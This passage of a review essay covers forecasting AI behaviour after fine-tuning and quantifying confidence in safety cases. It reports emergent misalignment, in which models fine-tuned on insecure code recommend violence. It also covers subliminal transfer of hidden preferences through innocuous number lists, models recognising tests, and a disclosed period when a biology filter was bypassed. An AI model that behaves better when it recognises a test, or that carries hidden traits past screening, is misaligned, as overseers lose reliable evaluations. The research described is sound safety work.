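Suppose one solution has a λ 0.5 lower than another's but a loss 0.001 higher. After 1,000 examples, the theory gives odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of the solution with the lower λ. After 10,000, the odds are about 220 to 1 in favour of the more accurate solution. More data of the same kind can therefore replace one way of solving a task with another, which could change conduct on unfamiliar inputs.

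*Patterning* (2026) uses the theory to choose training data. It measures how sensitive a network's internal structures are to the weight given to different kinds of data, then adjusts those weights to encourage or discourage a structure. The structures changed as predicted, but these predictions were about the network's internal organisation, not how often a behaviour would occur. Researchers have mostly tested the theory on models far smaller than commercial ones, and developers train by gradient descent, which only loosely resembles the Bayesian learning the theory describes.

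Influence functions estimate how a trained model would have differed if one training example had counted for slightly more. For an example z and a quantity f, such as the log probability of a particular false claim, the effect per unit of extra weight is

-∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

Here w stands for the trained weights, L(z, w) is the loss on the example, and ∇ measures how a quantity changes with the weights. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would move. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used the method on models with up to 52 billion weights to find the training passages that had most affected a given response.

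Influence functions work on models of a much more realistic size, but they mainly explain a model that already exists. A developer could use them to estimate how new data would affect the current checkpoint, but the estimate becomes less reliable as training moves the weights further from that checkpoint.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes recommended violence or called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards and 6% of the time on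 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tried 12 open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and separately on secure code, to subtract the damage that any fine-tuning does. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code in both runs. Three others showed the effect in one run but not the other, although the runs differed only in random seed.

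The checkpoints from these runs show that a test result can quickly become outdated. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, with no significant sign of misalignment, but its answers became sharply worse as the same training continued.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before the misalignment became statistically significant. But a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small increase. Each test consisted of 720 responses, and even if all of them had been independent and none misaligned, the upper bound on the rate of misaligned responses would have been about 0.4%.

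Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that the usual questions miss. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out prompts from the same subject area as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

shift = (rate after - rate before) / (1 - rate before)

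Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions from the original study, but their average shift in discrimination was 0.18. Two fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions typically differed by 0.28 in their shift on at least one behaviour, about four times what sampling error would explain. A guarantee about "misalignment" in general would therefore be too vague to protect a customer who cares about one particular kind.

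Model size does not yet reliably predict susceptibility. Schreiber and Goldstein found that susceptibility rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67), but effects were consistent only above 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship in models with 4 to 70 billion weights, where average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both results may be right, since they cover different sizes and kinds of data, but together they give developers no usable formula. The extreme values are also harder to interpret, because Ministral lost some general ability in fine-tuning, which may have raised its score, and the LoRA setup left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged.

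### Preferences hidden in numbers

With insecure code, a careful reader could at least see that something was wrong with the data. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, works with data that looks harmless. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Delete every response that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
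3. Fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, without mentioning owls.

A student model trained on number lists from a teacher model often names the teacher's favourite animal as its own. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed this effect and extended it to politicians. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on ordinary number lists named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% after training on lists from a teacher that favoured him. For one of the animal preferences, they also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Its AUROC was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5, so screening the data this way would have been almost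 useless.

The effect varies greatly. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral 8B, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured those animals. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on details of the training method. They found that it was strongest at intermediate sizes of the LoRA matrices and disappeared when training updated all the weights.

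The system prompt mattered just as much. In one experiment, Qwen's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the same default system prompt appeared in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both, it reached 97.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to transmit behaviour. This fragility makes accidental transmission less worrying, but it also makes prediction harder, because the same data can have almost no effect or a very large one depending on settings that seem unimportant.

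Other experiments have found subliminal learning outside the original setup. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, and a judge with a hidden preference scored each one. The student still acquired the preference through the scores. When the judge had the same preference but came from a different model, the researchers detected no transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits similar to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's trait could miss part of the change.

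Training can change a student model's internal representations as well as its answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested how students trained only on numbers represented images. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated images moved closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher expressed hatred of the trait, although students of such teachers rarely named it as their favourite.

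Cloud and colleagues partly explained this transfer by proving that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs will generally move the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size after thousands of steps. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent between models with a shared origin, but that others have found it between different models when the training questions cover many subjects.

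### Forecasts from activations

If people can't see a problem in the data, the model's own response to the data might reveal it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) defines it as the average difference between the activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't:

persona vector = average of (activations with the trait - activations without it)

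*Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced a method that represents traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts as directions in a model's activations. Before fine-tuning, a developer can measure how much further the training responses lie along a trait's vector than the model's own responses to the same prompts. Larger differences tended to go with larger changes in the trait after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B could still steer the finished assistant. This suggests that developers could prepare the measure early and keep using it as training continues.

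A correlation can show which datasets are riskier without predicting how often a behaviour will occur. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast that rate in *From Data to Behavior*. They averaged the activations that the training examples produced, scaled the average, and added it to the untrained model's activations while it answered test questions. They used the resulting answers as the forecast. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite, with training data that appeared unrelated to it.

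| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but is too low by a factor of 4.5, and the fourth is completely wrong. Even the good results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of scaling factors and reported the best result for each. A developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which factor to choose.

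### Forecasts on models and datasets nobody had used

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. A forecaster had to give the probability that fine-tuning would increase a kind of misbehaviour significantly, and by more than harmless fine-tuning usually does. For the final test, they held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so both the model and the data were new to the forecaster.

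Their own system combines four numbers, all available before the target model is trained:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour rose in earlier experiments
- how consistently the data pushes towards it, as rated by a language model that has inspected the data
- how strongly the data pushes towards any of the 16 kinds
- how often the target model already chooses the bad answer

On the held-out cases, the system had an AUROC of 0.801. Leading language models that read only a description of the experiment and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, hardly better than guessing. The system also did better than forecasters that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data, which suggests that results from small models are a poor guide to large ones.

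The system predicted 69.7% of cases correctly on a test set balanced between cases with and without an increase. In the original benchmark, about 22% of cases showed an increase. If the system is equally accurate on both groups, then out of 1,000 cases at that rate, it would predict no increase for about 610, and about 67 of those would show one anyway. A prediction of no increase would therefore lower the estimated risk from 22% to 11%. This helps a developer decide which training runs to inspect first, but it is far from a guarantee.

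The forecasts are also not specific enough for a behavioural guarantee. They give the probability of a significant increase, but not the resulting rate, and they cover multiple-choice answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. When Chen and colleagues used the system to remove suspicious examples from real training data, misbehaviour on the multiple-choice questions mostly fell, but in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1 the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

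### Measuring one domain to predict another

Forecasts become considerably better once the model has been trained and tested on part of the problem. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give, for example, unsafe medical advice, then measured unsafe advice on other subjects such as cooking. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed approximately

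Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a rate into standard deviations. Suppose a is -0.5 and b is 0.8. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe cooking advice 31% of the time, and if the medical rate rose to 90%, the cooking rate would be about 70%.

The team tested the formula by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. For sycophancy, the predictions typically explained 94% of the variation in rates. For unsafe advice they explained 67%, and some models departed clearly from the pattern. After training on advice about extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B had a slope b of 0.16 for medical advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

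The formula is also useful for deciding how to train. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved models along the same line, so they spread less unsafe advice only when they also learned less of it. Updating only the last few layers made the line less steep, which could limit how far the damage spreads if a customer's data contains bad advice that nobody has noticed. But Mukherjee and colleagues deliberately trained their models to misbehave, and the line may not hold at rates as low as 10 in 100,000.

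### Had anyone forecast the surprises?

The best evidence suggests that most experts did not foresee emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the discovery was published considered the result highly unexpected. Neither generalisation bounds nor scaling laws for loss could have predicted it, because the bounds cover only data like the training data, and the loss on the insecure code used for training fell as usual.

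Researchers still guess wrong about the details. van der Weijden and colleagues expected subliminal learning to weaken when the teacher could use only one-digit numbers, because shorter numbers leave less room for a hidden signal, but it became stronger. Apollo Research and OpenAI likewise learned by measurement that verbalised evaluation awareness had risen during a training run.

The designers of the newer forecasting systems already knew that narrow training can have broad effects, an advantage nobody had in 2025. Chen and colleagues' system also needs a description of a misbehaviour to estimate its probability, so it couldn't have identified a kind that no one had thought of. They propose withholding some kinds of misbehaviour during development and checking whether the system still flags the datasets that cause them.

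## How much confidence the whole safety argument deserves

Every number in a behavioural guarantee depends on the assumptions in the argument behind it. A bound from tests assumes that the grader works and that users will send prompts like the tested ones, and a proof assumes that the specification describes the harm. If one of these assumptions is false, the true failure rate can be far above the stated limit, and the calculation will not show it.

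### When the argument itself is wrong

When a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe, it really gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the probability that readers actually need as

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a developer calculates that an agent has a one in a million chance of destroying a customer's data. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument fails, and a 1% chance of the harm if it does. Then

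P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the developer ran a thousand times as many tests and lowered its own figure to one in a billion, the total would fall by only 1%.

The correction matters much less for common behaviours. Suppose the developer forecasts 10 false tool claims per 100,000 turns, and the reviewer again gives the argument a 1% chance of failing, which would make the rate 200 per 100,000. The average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, is about 12 per 100,000.

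A 1% chance that a safety argument fails is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as leading journals are, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures come from other fields, but safety arguments about language models may also contain errors, since they have many steps and concern systems that nobody fully understands.

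To estimate P(sound), the paper separates the background theory, the model of the particular situation, and the calculation:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 included failures of two of these kinds. Miscopying the old rate of fabricated facts was a mistake in calculation. The calculator-hacking forecast failed mainly because the simulator was an inadequate model of real use.

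When an argument puts a risk at one in a million, doubt about the argument should raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. With moderate estimates, the doubt could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, in reply to the objection that the exercise is hopeless because some doubt always remains. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. Independence is hard to achieve in practice, since two teams that use the same grader could make the same mistake.

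### A safety case for the tool example

Developers can set out the whole argument in a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence (test results and other records), and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries have since adopted them.

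Take the guarantee of at most 10 false tool claims per 100,000 turns of ordinary chat in the four weeks after release. A short safety case for it might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The rate in simulated conversations is low enough | The grader flagged 4 of 100,000 turns, so the 95% upper bound is 9.2 |
| 2. The grader misses few false claims | It caught 98 of 100 planted ones |
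| 3. Real prompts and tools will resemble the simulated ones (**weakest link**) | Earlier forecasts from the same simulator |
| 4. The model does not behave better because it recognises the simulation | A detector classified simulated and real conversations as tests about equally often |
| 5. The system will not change during the four weeks | The developer has frozen the weights, system prompt and tools |

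The argument is that the guarantee holds if all five claims do. Claim 3 is the weakest. The simulated rate is 4 and the limit is 10, so the guarantee fails if the simulation underestimates the rate by more than a factor of 2.5. At least three of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by more than that. If this simulator is no better, claim 3 has at least a 15% chance of being false, and collecting more simulated turns would not lower that chance.

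The developer could instead guarantee at most 40 per 100,000. Only one of the 20 forecasts was too low by more than a factor of ten, so the doubt about claim 3 would fall to about 5%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off between the strength of a claim and the confidence it deserves.

### Adding up the doubts

If the top claim needs every supporting claim to be true, and the claims are independent, confidence in it is at least the product of the confidence in each. Suppose an assessor gives claim 1 a confidence of 95%, claim 3 85%, and the other three 99% each. The product is 78%. A more cautious method allows for claims that are related, by adding up the doubts:

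confidence in the whole ≥ 1 - (sum of the doubts about each part)

The assessor's doubts about the five claims are 5%, 15%, 1%, 1% and 1%, which add up to 23%, so confidence in the whole argument is at least 77%. Because of the 15% doubt, confidence could not exceed 85% under either method, even if the assessor had no doubts about the other four claims.

Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to part of a published safety case for the claim that an AI system can't give attackers significant help with cyberattacks. This part has only seven components, but 95% confidence in this part required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, particularly for judgements about the future. A complete safety case would have many more components.

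To get figures for the individual parts, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method that uses language models in place of experts. In the standard method, a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues value their version because others can repeat the process and inspect the reasoning. But if the models share a blind spot, their estimates could agree closely and still be wrong.

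Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidence in each supporting claim or adding up the doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they reserve these methods for special cases. Both methods make confidence fall at every level of a large argument, almost regardless of its content. They now choose the calculation according to how the supporting claims work together. If code review and testing look for the same faults in different ways, each catches some of the faults the other misses, so confidence in the result can be higher than in either one. If the supporting claims cover separate parts of the problem, they take a weighted average. They then multiply the result by the confidence in any condition on which the reasoning step depends, such as the completeness of a list of hazards.

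### Implausible results

Methods for quantifying confidence in a safety argument had a poor record. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. For nine of the methods, they found examples that produced implausible answers. The other three had no worked example suitable for the test.

One of the methods scores how well the evidence supports a claim of safety. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument about 21 hazards. When they made the evidence about one hazard strongly unfavourable, the score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, so the argument still passed. When they then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

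Another method calculated about 90% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was almost certain the list of hazards was complete, and still calculated 86% when the assessor was almost certain it was incomplete. A questionnaire for judging the person who compiled such a list could give top marks to an engineer with a long history of incompetence if that history was documented.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods works. One method's developers had tested it on 31 master's students. When a student judged the same argument twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-point scale. The evidence for another method was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate.

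Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from calculating confidence in arguments that are already unsound. In their approach, assessors calculate confidence only after they have accepted every claim and reasoning step as true. They would reject the argument with one badly supported hazard before calculating its average score.

The reply deals with the counterexamples but makes the result depend on people's judgement about which claims to accept. Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. Avoiding known failures does not show that the remaining numbers are accurate.

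### Searching for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's wider approach, Assurance 2.0, puts most of the effort into finding defeaters, which are reasons an argument could fail. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says that confidence should depend on how many potential defeaters the assessors have considered and dealt with, and how serious those were. The aim is to examine the argument so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

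In the tool example, a defeater for claim 3 is that the simulated search never times out, although the real one does. The developer can check this by comparing how often the two searches time out. If the defeater is real, the developer has to fix the simulator, change the guarantee, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Identifying a defeater often improves safety more than stating a confidence percentage, because engineers then know what to investigate.

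People who have written an argument tend to look for reasons to believe it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives this as a reason to search deliberately for defeaters. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in people from outside the company to find flaws.

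An undiscovered defeater can be mundane. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* describes one that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, some of the traffic from outside contractors who collected human ratings of the company's models bypassed the filters for dangerous biology questions. About 50,000 people took part, in some 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic reanalysed the exchanges, it found 1,197 potentially worrying conversations, but none that clearly gave anyone significant help towards a biological or chemical threat. It still raised its estimate of the risk, because a safeguard it had relied on had been off for months. The safety argument had therefore been unsound for almost a year, though this apparently caused no harm.

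Outsiders might have found that gap by checking the traffic, but other defeaters are much harder to imagine in advance, as emergent misalignment was before researchers discovered it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that traditional safety assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a large neural network. They advise relying on simpler guards that engineers understand. In a self-driving car, for example, an emergency brake with its own radar can stop the car whatever the neural network outputs.

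### What developers mean by "low"

Anthropic states its conclusions about catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeats the overall assessment that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" and refers readers to the company's August risk report for the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out that reasoning as eight main claims. Claim 2 is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a model could misbehave often in small ways and still meet this description. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". This concerns only the probability that the problem exists, so "very unlikely" is not on the same scale as "low".

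Four claims support Claim 3. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how the company trained these particular models, each make it "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. For a reader who starts at even odds and takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%, the combined probability is about 2% if the four provide independent evidence, but about 20% if they all depend on the same evidence. Some overlap seems likely, since judgements about earlier models presumably relied on similar assessments.

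The report's limitations section lists several ways its safety argument could fail. Models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow.

METR reviewed this part of the report from outside. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary by thezvi, summarises the outcome as METR questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low. The agreement is useful, but reviewers who see only the report can't find a switched-off filter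 that the report's writers don't know about.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents earlier in a model's life, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new complexity at each level of ability.

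The proposal partly answers a criticism from Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety assurance. They object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because its developer looked for problems and found none. They point out that aircraft are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, not just because they don't crash in tests. In established industries, work on a safety case begins when development does and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a document merely justifies a decision the company has already made. They found a basic flaw in the cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues used, which offers evidence for a claim with no argument to explain how the evidence supports it.

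A safety case for training is harder to support than one for release, because current methods cannot reliably predict how further training will change a model.

Companies also need to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, mostly drawn from practice in other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practice of all 12 would have scored 54%.

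All 12 policies scored below 25% on defining the risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A safety case cannot show that a risk is acceptable until someone has defined "acceptable". Most policies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that they graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Companies have also revised their policies since.

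### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Since tests cannot show that software meets aviation's target of 10^-9 per hour, regulators accept it largely on the basis of how its developers built and checked it. The standard, DO-178C, sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more serious. Rushby (2017) gives these totals, where "independent" means that someone other than the developer has to do the checking:

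| Software level | Objectives | Of which independent |
|---|---|---|
| A (most critical) | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

Meeting 71 objectives does not establish how often a system will fail. Rushby tried to quantify confidence partly because, he notes, engineers need some idea of how much of it they lose at the lower levels. The better evidence comes from long experience of aircraft built this way. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, as Barrett and colleagues note, and no long record with systems that stay the same.

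The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. Engineers estimate a plant's rate by working out which combinations of failures could damage the core and how likely each failure is. They have failure records for pumps and valves from many plants. Some nuclear safety cases also include a number in the top claim, such as the probability that a shutdown system fails when needed, and support it with numerical evidence throughout the argument.

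The estimates still depend on engineers having thought of the important combinations, and they again require more judgement for software than for pumps. Graydon and Holloway make the related point about safety arguments in general that, although some industries have reliability data for components, there is usually no comparable data on how well a given kind of evidence supports a given claim.

### Do the numbers inform or mislead?

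Vague words can lead to bad decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Stating the odds as a number would have exposed the disagreement. Stelling and colleagues point out that published numerical limits would also make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company relaxes its standards.

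Their opposite example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had serious concerns about how rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway worry that people trust precise-looking figures more than a verbal assessment with equally little support.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision makers have to work with rough probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. It accepts that estimates of AI risk are imprecise, disputed and partly based on experts' qualitative judgements, but says the same is true of risk management generally. The argument supports using rough numbers to decide whether a danger deserves attention. It gives much less support to a claim that the chance of disaster is below one in a million, since a small flaw in the reasoning could mean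 the true chance is a hundred times higher.

A developer can reduce the risk of false precision by publishing its confidence in each supporting claim and explaining why. In the tool example, "78% confident, mainly because of doubts about the simulator" is more informative than "78%" or "fairly confident". Readers who disagree about the simulator can substitute their own figure and recalculate.

The reliability of the experts who supply these figures is largely unknown. Judgements that a catastrophe is unlikely are almost impossible to score, because if none happens, the risk could still have been one in a million or one in ten. Evidence about more ordinary behaviour is mixed. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were mostly within a factor of two but tended to be too low, and the experts surveyed did not expect emergent misalignment. In neither case did experts state confidence levels for a long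 series of judgements, so neither can show how often they would have been right when they were 95% confident.

Graydon and Holloway suggest comparing past confidence assessments with the accidents that followed. If systems with high scores had as many accidents as systems with low ones, the scores would not measure confidence in safety. Such a study would be slow in most industries, where accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. But AI developers could have the outcomes for common failures, such as false claims about tool use, within weeks of each release.
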